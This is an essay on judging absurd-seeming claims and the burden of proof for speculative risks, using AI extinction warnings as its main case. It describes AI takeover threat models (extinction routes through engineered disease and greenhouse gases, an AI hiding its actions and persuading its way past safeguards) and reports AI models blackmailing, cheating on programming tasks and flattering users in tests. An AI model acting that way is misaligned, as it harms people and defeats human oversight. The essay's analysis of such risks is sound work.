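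The probability you should give something when you don't know whether it will happen depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. In MacKay's example of a football match, somebody with no idea of the result gives a third each to a win, a draw and a loss. If the question were only whether Brazil will win, the same ignorance would suggest a half. Forecasts of the distant future usually have many more than three possible outcomes. If there are twenty incompatible ways to power cities in 2100, spreading confidence evenly gives each 5%, which is already close to what many people mean by "far-fetched".

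The result also depends on the scoring rule. The main alternative, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so the penalty for a single mistake on a yes-or-no question is at most 1. Under it, the person who says 1% does worse than the person who says 50% only if more than about a quarter of the claims come true. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while its rival Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

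In the essay with the security guard and the painted rock, Alexander also imagines a futurist who denies that anything will ever change and ends up with the best record of all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Rock is Strong* that this could not happen if anyone kept score, because the futurist would lose everything the first time something he had given almost no chance came true. Mowshowitz is right about the logarithmic score, if "almost no chance" is small enough, but wrong about the Brier score, which he also mentions. If one change in a thousand happens, a futurist who always says zero gets a total Brier penalty of 1, barely worse than the 0.999 of a perfectly calibrated rival who always says 0.1%.

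Mowshowitz makes a better point, which is that rejecting ridiculous claims is more reliable for some kinds of claim than for others. A rule that rejects every perpetual-motion machine will never be wrong, but one that rejects every odd-sounding medical treatment will be wrong quite often, because nothing in physics prevents such a treatment from working. Alexander had imagined a sceptic who is right 99.9% of the time but once wrongly condemned fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that some doctors hoped would help against Covid. Mowshowitz calculates that this rate means one mistake in a thousand columns, or about ten years of writing two a week. He doubts that anyone who takes on live medical disputes could be that accurate, so we can infer little from a person's good record on Bigfoot about how well they will judge new drugs.

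### Where the questions stop

In 2022 Alexander made fun of Neom, a development in the Saudi desert. Its centrepiece, The Line, was to be a skyscraper 170 kilometres long and about as tall as One World Trade Center. His main argument was that the project was absurd. A reader objected that absurdity is a poor argument, especially from somebody who believes in the multiverse and the dangers of AI, both of which many people find absurd.

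Alexander's defence in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* is that every argument depends on an absurdity judgement somewhere. Even if he had carefully calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would still have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that by studying what their other projects cost, but then he would be assuming that they have no amazing secret construction technology. Any evidence about that would rest on some further assumption. It would be closed-minded to question no assumptions, but nobody can finish questioning all of them. At some point we have to trust our own judgement, so Alexander asks why we shouldn't do so at the start.

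One answer is that we can't do without absurdity judgements, as Alexander says, but some are much safer to rely on than others. Nobody has ever built a skyscraper 170 kilometres long, so a feeling that it can't be done draws on little experience. But people have built a great many ordinary buildings, so we know roughly how much costs vary and how hard it would be to hide a revolution in construction. The calculation replaces a judgement about something unprecedented with one about something familiar. It could also have shown that the budget was reasonable.

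Alexander recommends that writers stop arguing as soon as their readers agree. Hardly anyone thought Neom was a good idea, so he saw no need for calculations. He is less forgiving of appeals to absurdity when readers are divided. The sceptics he consulted about extrasensory perception and Atlantis were little help because they only called the claims absurd. He also worries that readers who already doubted Neom will count his agreement as further evidence, even though he had thought about it no harder than they had.

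*Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) reported in May that the company had put off further work on The Line and was redesigning it to make it cheaper. The company once hoped for 1.5 million residents in Neom by 2030 and now aims for up to 100,000. Alexander's judgement looks good so far, but one success is little evidence that his sense of the absurd is reliable in general. Had he given The Line a 1% chance, he would beat someone who said 50% by about 0.7 points if it is never built, but lose by 3.9 points if it is built.

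A person thinking alone has no readers to tell them when to stop. Alexander says Yudkowsky's three circumstances don't help much either, because they cover cases where someone has already supplied the facts that contradict the first impression. He offers four partial remedies, which he calls parts of a mediocre answer.

The first is calibration practice, which means making many forecasts with probabilities and checking how often they come true. Someone whose 1% forecasts come true a third of the time is dismissing ideas too soon. A few dozen forecasts are enough to reveal an error that large, but not to show whether "one in a million" should have been "one in a thousand". Even if a perfect forecaster gives each of a hundred independent claims a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them will come true. Practice questions also tend to have answers within a year or so, whereas Yudkowsky's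 complaint is about forecasts for fifty years ahead.

Alexander also recommends listening when someone trustworthy brings evidence and asks for a second look. He had resisted this idea, comparing it to answering a child's question about a maths problem with "ask a grown-up". But he thinks anyone who really does reconsider when challenged does better than almost everyone.

Somebody still has to notice the mistake, so he suggests that everyone occasionally investigate something they are absolutely sure of. If 500 people each pick one of a hundred common certainties at random, there is less than a 1% chance that nobody picks a given one. Whoever picks a false one must still be able to see that it is false and get other people to listen.

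Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why the claim came up. If someone wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, they can dismiss the idea at once. Neom deserves more thought because a government said it would build it, and anyone who calls the plan absurd has to explain why a government would waste $500 billion on it. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. He admits that this is uncomfortably close to attacking people's motives instead of their arguments, which he hates. This kind of explanation is also too easy, because one can find a discreditable motive behind many true claims, as with De Forest, who had shares to sell but was right about the Atlantic.

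## What a speculative risk claim must show before it deserves action

Alexander could call Neom absurd without further argument because nobody wanted him to do anything about it. People who warn about a new technology usually do want action, such as a law, research funding or a halt to the work, so their listeners have to decide how much evidence a warning needs before they act on it. One answer is that whoever gives the warning must first produce evidence that the danger is real. The opposing answer is that weaker evidence is enough when there is more to lose.

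### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann (2007) defends the stricter standard in *If and Then*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules). He describes a common kind of sentence that makes a mere possibility look inevitable. The first half mentions a technology that might exist one day, and the second half names a consequence that demands attention now.

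His clearest example is about ageing. If we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is true, but people can shorten it to the claim that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is complicit in murder, which ignores whether the research has any real prospect of success.

A trend can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that connect the brain to a computer. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, it would be about 170 bits a minute by 2020, or 22 letters. If it multiplied by the same factor every year, it would be about 1.4 million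 bits a minute, hundreds of times faster than anyone can talk. Two measurements aren't enough to know which to expect. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, at best about half the speed of conversation, so the forecast was too early but not unreasonable.

Nordmann thinks that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. He contrasts this with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any new inventions or scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with a debate about the ethics of life under water.

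Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that anyone who imagines 2050 without human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann interprets this as saying we must take seriously whatever we can't rule out, and compares it to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. That would be a bad argument, but Bostrom is also right that someone who plans for a future without such machines is making a forecast too, and needs grounds for it. Nordmann called human-level AI by 2050 "incredible", and few people who follow the field would say so now.

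### Mere possibilities

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a name for arguments that rest on what a technology could do. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls them mere possibility arguments. The negative version goes like this:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So A should not happen.

An argument that only shows harm is possible is sometimes good enough. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is loaded, but he should still listen, since he has almost nothing to gain by pulling the trigger.

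People can invent arguments about speculative risks without limit. Almost anything we do could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. One is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible. Tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ might prove poisonous after years of use, but they might also cure people whom existing drugs can't.

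The other test is whether the harm would be just as possible without the technology. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but any useful technology might do that, including whichever one was funded instead. The test also applies to benefits. Nanotechnology might give us a cheap way to take the salt out of seawater, but biotechnology might too, so this is no reason to fund nanotechnology in particular.

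The bare claim that AI could wipe us out fails the first test, because AI could also save us, for instance by stopping a plague. A takeover by machines does better on the second test, because it can't happen if nobody builds the machines. An engineered plague does worse, because people might make one without AI, so anyone who cites it has to argue that AI makes it more likely. In each case, the person giving the warning has to show more than that the harm is possible. Hansson imagines a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. The answer to him is that smoking kills about half of smokers early.

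Hansson is just as critical of people who dismiss warnings too easily. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson 2004) lists ten common mistakes, including the "proof-seeking fallacy" of concluding that we should do nothing because nobody has proved the danger, and the "delay fallacy" of putting off every decision because we will know more later. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson 2011) adds that a possibility is more serious if it is new, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with a complex system. Runaway AI would meet all of these criteria, but so would many things that will never happen, so the criteria can only help us decide which possibilities to examine first.

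### Three routes to extinction

Vermeer, the RAND researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that he calls extinction forecasts prophecies because every one of them depends on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. He said people nevertheless present them as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts.

Vermeer had already tested part of the story. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a 2025 study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anybody survived.

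| Route | What stands in the way | Could it cause extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't hit everybody, poison all farmland, or raise as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs | Probably not |
| Engineered diseases | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too | Plausibly |
| Heating the planet | Carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, but much stronger gases would not | Yes, if an AI could get enough of those gases made in secret |

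A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone. They also worked out that a few hundred megatons of the strongest greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make every year, would make the Earth uninhabitable.

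The team had expected to find no such scenario but found two they could not dismiss. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. He adds that it could not happen by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going once there were no humans to maintain it. He thinks it would fail if it lacked any of these abilities, but that someone might build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. The Los Angeles Times column says the RAND team thought extinction probably should be ruled out, which is a stronger claim than any in Vermeer's article.

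Vermeer's requirements may be too strict. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI that had taken permanent control would have billions of years to find the last survivors, or could order some people to kill the rest. Isolated communities would then be much less of an obstacle. But this reply assumes that the AI has already taken control, which most sceptics doubt.

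Anyone can check at least some of the study's assumptions, such as how many warheads exist and how much gas it would take to overheat the planet. The study says much less about whether an AI would ever try to use either. It gives no probability for that, so a minister who has read it still doesn't know whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

### Whether anything could refute the warning

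Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a more serious version of Vermeer's complaint. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The book argues that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

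Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on parables. The chapter with the main argument includes a conversation between two fictional aliens and a series of scenes at an imaginary AI company, but almost no research on real AI systems. They expect a theory about how training works to predict something about the systems we already have, though they don't expect anyone to produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence. Nobody can test a theory in time if it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

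Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that we could be equally suspicious of anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everybody, but without specific evidence, we should assume he isn't.

Friendly behaviour from an AI should reassure us less than cookies from a colleague. We trust the colleague because we know a great deal about people, and hardly any of them poison offices. Nobody has similar experience of machines more capable than we are. The cookies would also be weaker evidence of his character if he knew he would lose his job unless he seemed generous. In the terms of Bayes' rule, friendly behaviour is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, if an AI that only seems friendly would behave in much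 the same way. But the ratio is still above 1 if such an AI would sometimes behave badly, so years of good behaviour in unfamiliar situations should reassure us somewhat.

The essay also calls the theory unfalsifiable while saying that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch them at it. These claims are in tension, because if the theory does predict this, the observation counts against it. Barnett and colleagues make a stronger objection when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models and then declared their theory compatible with them. The remedy is for people to write down their predictions beforehand.

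As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in an online appendix of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users. They say this is just what alien drives would produce. Barnett and his colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human, so a theory of "human drives" fits better. They may be right, but both theories fit these cases better than the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. One reader of the essay remarked that an AI needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a human who became superintelligent might be a disaster too.

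Another reader argued that the case for danger has to be logical, because the worst behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. Logic can show what follows from the premises, but a premise such as "training will not give an AI the preferences we intend" has to be tested against evidence. The essay's main counterclaim needs testing too. The essay argues that we will have time to notice and correct problems because AIs will become powerful gradually, passing through a stage where, as with Microsoft, nobody can simply switch them off but they can't take over the world either. If so, corrections that work on one generation of AI should mostly keep working on the next.

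### Unstated assumptions and interested parties

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* deals with one book, while Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that any advanced AI would depend on. Many moved from AI to "artificial general intelligence" without properly defining it or explaining how we would get there. Some gave precise-looking probabilities. One put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5% and assumed that it would threaten our existence as soon as it was created. The reviewers conclude that these futures are mostly "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have instead of our actual ones.

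The review is good evidence that these papers leave a lot out, but poor evidence that the risk is small, since someone can argue badly for a true conclusion. The reviewers also searched only two databases of academic journals, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They list questions to ask about any such forecast. Some are relevant to whether the forecast is true, such as whether it assumes exponential growth. Others, such as whether the author uses dramatic imagery or has a financial interest, are relevant only to how far to trust the author.

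In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the real answer to the extinction claims is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that AI companies have been allowed to set the terms of the debate and have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

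She could have asked how anybody arrives at such a number, and Ball is right to want that question asked, but criticising the framing doesn't replace asking it. A company may have selfish reasons to advertise a real danger. Ball notes that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years ago, and neither of them ran an AI company. The other side has interested parties too, including Mechanize and Nvidia. If everyone who knows the subject has something to gain, that is a reason to pay people with no stake in the answer to check the premises.

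### When the stakes lower the bar

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance and some of our most important ethical projects would be off limits. She called speculation a red herring. In her view, people should work on whatever does the most good, even if that isn't the problem most likely to arise. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leads to the same conclusion, since an unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

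Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the chance of losing 10,000 units. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves on average

½ × *p* × 10,000 = 5,000*p*

It is worth buying if 5,000*p* is more than 1, or *p* is more than 1 in 5,000. Someone who is 99.9% sure nothing will go wrong should therefore still buy it, because it costs 1 unit and saves 5 on average.

The size of a possible loss doesn't by itself justify every precaution. The table shows how likely the same loss must be before precautions of different prices and quality are worth buying.

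| Cost of the precaution | If it removes half the risk | If it removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.02% | 1% |
| 100 units | 2% | Never worth it |
| 1,000 units | 20% | Never worth it |

A person who puts the chance at 1% should buy the cheap precaution that works well and refuse all the expensive ones. So no single level of evidence determines whether a danger "deserves action". Nordmann's point about scarce attention also matters here, because assessing a warning takes attention as well as money. If a government hears a thousand warnings like this one, even a brief study of each takes a lot of attention in total.

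Vermeer opposes shutting AI down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is "highly uncertain". But he supports cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases, and funding research on AI safety. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone, so less would be lost by taking them as precautions against AI. His case against a shutdown is weaker, because "highly uncertain" could describe a 10% chance or one in a million, and whether a shutdown is justified depends on which it is.

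### Pascal's mugging

If high stakes can make up for low probability, someone can always respond to doubt by claiming higher stakes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky invented and Bostrom later developed, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you with something far more valuable. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in a trillion. He then promises you ten trillion times what is in the wallet, so on average you come out ahead by handing it over. If you lower your estimate, he can simply promise more.

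Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A similar argument can make the distant future outweigh everything else. Suppose one project will certainly help people alive today, and another has some tiny chance of helping people in the far future. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, explains that if we count everyone's welfare equally and compare the projects by the total welfare we expect from each, the second is better so long as it would help enough people if it succeeded.

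Some philosophers would ignore very small chances, but they disagree about how small. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog, reports that the Marquis de Condorcet set the limit at about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel at 1 in a million. A recent proposal sets it at 1 in 2 quadrillion. The higher limits would rule out much sensible behaviour. A cyclist who rides 35 miles has about a 1 in a million chance of dying, yet nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* gives the example of people who campaign in American elections, whose chance of changing the result may be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Nobody dismisses campaigning for that reason alone.

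Thorstad's better reply is that promising a huge payoff doesn't justify giving a claim a "nontrivial" probability. For every god who rewards believers, we can name another who punishes them. Thorstad invents a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give it a probability below 1 in 10^100. People can make countless such claims about the distant future, and most contradict each other, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities. This is Hansson's test of alternative effects again. To pass it, a claim's proponents must give some reason to think it more likely than its rivals.

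The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in a comment on the post that Thorstad can't treat his own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. Chappell finds it just as extreme to be nearly certain that people won't settle around other stars in the next two thousand years. He also thinks that refusing to name any probability amounts to giving the danger no weight. This seems right, but anyone who does name a probability owes a reason for it, whether it is 1% or one in a quadrillion.

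Hubinger's warning isn't a Pascal's mugging, because a 10% chance isn't tiny. Someone who thinks 10% is far too high has to argue for a lower figure. The comparison becomes fair only if a person who can't defend 10% argues instead that any chance at all justifies action because trillions of future lives are at stake.

### Multiplying the steps

One way to defend a probability estimate is to break the argument into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by Joe Carlsmith first circulated in 2021, lists six claims about the years up to 2070 and estimates how likely each is if all the earlier ones are true.

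| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable and can plan strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
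| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

This method helps people find out where they disagree. A reader who thinks it will be fairly easy to make AI safe might change the 40% in the third row to 10%, which would lower the total to about 1.3%. Someone who objects to the first row can argue about computers without also arguing about human nature.

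When multiplying the probabilities of several steps, small changes to each can greatly change the result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but six at 50% give less than 2%. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He suggested a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the first stage has proved stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later stages should go up. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and then 80% at each of the others, his overall chance would have been 16%. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same result, as the RAND team found when it looked for ways to cause human extinction.

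Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and believe a claim because it makes a good story. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made a better story, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A vivid account of how AI takes over can mislead readers in the same way. Writing out the steps helps by forcing them to notice how many things have to happen.

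A useful check is to list the steps for the opposite conclusion as well. Suppose we will be safe only if four safeguards all work, and each has an independent 90% chance of working. Then the chance of disaster is 34%. But if any one of the four is enough, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000.

### The sceptics' premises

Some sceptics think any one safeguard would be enough, because an AI could kill us only if people built it, gave it resources, automated the economy, let it near dangerous weapons and failed to turn it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one".

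In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument and two other popular ones as premises and conclusions. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The researchers doubt that the later safeguards would hold. A superintelligence is by definition much better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion, so it could probably talk or trade its way past all of them. The safeguards therefore aren't independent. If one ability would defeat all four, and there is a 10% chance that the AI has it, the chance of disaster is at least 10%, not 1 in 10,000.

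That objection is important, but much of its force comes from the definition. Someone who doubts that intelligence can get a machine everything it needs, as Marcus does, will want to know how it would get a chip factory. Pinker's advice not to build such a machine has a different weakness. People who see no danger in the machine have no reason not to build it, so anyone who follows his advice is taking the warning seriously.

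The second argument, from Nordmann, is that talk of future disasters distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. Searches for AI ethics have held steady or risen. This is weak evidence against the distraction claim, because nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. But the people who make the claim should have to support it, particularly if they want others to meet a strict burden of proof.

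The third argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or foolish, so we should work on human failings and not worry about a takeover. The Los Angeles Times column similarly tells readers to worry about the humans, not the machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "human failings" include building a machine that we can't control, the argument is true but useless. To avoid that failing, somebody would have to study how people might lose control of a machine.

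### What both sides could ask for

The two standards are closer than they seem. Nordmann didn't want to ban all thought about the future. *From Nano to Quantum* recounts that he and the sociologist Arie Rip later asked for a "reality check" on technological promises before anyone debates their ethics. The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts speculation as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on. Roache's side can accept this too, because deciding whether a danger is worth preventing requires some idea of how likely it is.

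Someone who gives a warning should therefore explain how the harm could happen, though not in every detail. A beginner who plays a grandmaster at chess can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him, because he knows that the grandmaster is far better and wants to win. A person who warns about AI has to give reasons for believing both things about the machine. Details matter more when they would settle a question, as when the RAND team calculated how much gas it would take to make the planet uninhabitable.

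The premises should also be separate enough for a critic to reject one and see how that affects the conclusion. A parable makes this difficult because readers can't tell which features of the story are supposed to be true of AI. Calling the risk a "hoax" also makes it difficult, because readers can't tell which of Carlsmith's six steps the critic rejects.

Both sides should also say beforehand what they expect to see. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training only makes AIs appear to have good intentions, models should behave worse the further they get from the situations they were trained for, and fixes that work on weak models should often fail on stronger ones. We should worry less if the fixes keep working through several generations, and more if they keep failing in ways the sceptics didn't expect, for the same reason that surprising predictions impressed Kelly. Vermeer's team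 committed itself to a sceptical hypothesis that a single convincing scenario could refute.

How much support a warning needs depends on the action proposed. Halting an entire industry should require well-supported premises and some successful predictions, but little more than a mechanism that nobody has ruled out is needed to justify having a few researchers test those premises. Governments similarly pay for telescopes to look for asteroids without first having to believe that one is on its way.

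## What a feeling of absurdity or a likeness to fiction is evidence of

People usually react to a warning before examining any of its premises. They feel that the conclusion is absurd, or they remember a film in which the same thing happened. What we can learn from such a reaction depends on its cause. One cause is what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether one believes its conclusion. Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning*, trace the research to a 1928 study that found this tendency.

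### Cheap cigarettes

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) introduced the experimental design that most later researchers have copied. Students at Plymouth Polytechnic read short passages in the style of news articles, on subjects such as smoking and police dogs. Each passage contained the two premises of a syllogism, an argument that relates three categories of things. The students had to say whether a conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true. The table gives examples, slightly reworded, and the share of students who said yes in each of three experiments.

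| Kind of argument | Example | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
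| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Suppose no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that those cheap cigarettes aren't addictive, however odd that sounds. But it doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette. In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted this invalid argument, the same percentage that accepted a valid argument for the same conclusion.

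A student who knew that all cigarettes are addictive could correctly give the Moorean reply that the valid argument against this claim must have a false premise. But the researchers had told the students to assume the premises and asked only whether the conclusion followed, so "no" was still the wrong answer.

When the students explained their answers, those who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion usually mentioned both premises, while those who rejected it more often brought up irrelevant information. Many students accepted one such argument and rejected another, so the difference was not simply between logical and illogical people. In the third experiment, everyone judged two of these arguments. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and so did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

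Belief affected people's judgments of invalid arguments more than their judgments of valid ones. Evans and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that people accept a conclusion if they agree with it and check the logic only if they don't. A feeling of absurdity would then be useful because it makes people check. But someone who finds the warning about AI absurd would also be likely to accept a bad argument that AI is harmless without checking its logic.

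The researchers offer other explanations, including that some students may not have understood that a conclusion has to be necessary, not just possible. The unbelievable conclusions were also only mildly unbelievable. Another group of students rated them about one point below the middle of a seven-point scale, and rated the believable ones near the top. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people reason when a conclusion strikes them as ridiculous.

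### Worse reasoning or a higher bar

In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that a statistical mistake was behind a view most psychologists had held for nearly thirty years, that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. Suppose a person calls an argument valid when it makes a strong enough impression. An unbelievable conclusion might make it easier to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Or it might only make the person require a stronger impression, and so say "valid" less often to both kinds.

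Comparing percentages can confuse these two effects. A better measure of how well someone tells the arguments apart is

separation = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones has a separation of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If she raises her bar and accepts 69% and 31%, the separation is 0.5 − (−0.5), which is still 1. The gap between the percentages has grown from 24 points to 38, but her ability to tell the arguments apart hasn't changed.

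*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that on the whole people separated valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believed the conclusions. The 1983 figures fit this less well, since by the formula above the 64 students in the second experiment had a separation of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones.

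The effect also differs between people, which the average doesn't show. In one of the pooled studies, 182 participants answered three trick questions, such as how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. (The answer is 100 days, though many people say 5.) Those who got at least one question right had a separation of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Those who got none right had separations of 0.49 and 0.55. So a feeling of absurdity seems to improve reasoning only in people who are inclined to stop and check.

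Trippas and colleagues also warn that people would give the same answers whether they required less evidence for believable conclusions or found all arguments for those conclusions, good or bad, stronger. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to distinguish these explanations by showing one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. They expected this pattern to appear between the groups only if people required different amounts of evidence, and it did appear. They conclude that people need less evidence to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

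Under Bayes' rule, believing an improbable conclusion requires more evidence than believing a probable one. But it is usually a mistake to require more evidence that the conclusion *follows* from the premises, because a valid argument can have a ridiculous conclusion. The exception is when the premises are already known to be true. If a page of algebra starts from true premises and ends in "1 = 2", one of its steps must be wrong.

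### When doubt about the conclusion is reasonable

Jonathan Evans, who led the 1983 experiments, later came to think they had set an odd standard. Over and Evans write that failing to suspend one's beliefs when a psychologist says to "cannot, in itself, be irrational". Outside the laboratory, people rarely have reason to assume that premises are true.

Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, give this example:

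1. If the UK builds more nuclear power plants, the environment will be safer.
2. The UK will build more nuclear power plants.
3. So the environment will be safer.

Many people say that the conclusion doesn't follow, although the argument is plainly valid. They may mean that they don't believe the first premise. Someone who gives the two premises probabilities of only 20% and 10% can give the conclusion any probability under the rule about adding up doubts. Disbelieving the conclusion is a mistake only for someone who still trusts the premises.

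People seem to reason with probabilities fairly well. When the three researchers asked for probabilities instead of a yes or no, participants obeyed the rules of probability more often than chance would predict. They did much better when they saw the premises and the conclusion together than when they judged each statement separately. In a similar experiment, reported in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, people who broke the rules were most often too doubtful of arguments whose premises they found unbelievable. So a little belief bias remains even by this more generous standard. A person who finds a conclusion absurd can test for this bias by writing down a probability for each premise and checking whether their doubts about the premises add up to at least their doubt about the conclusion.

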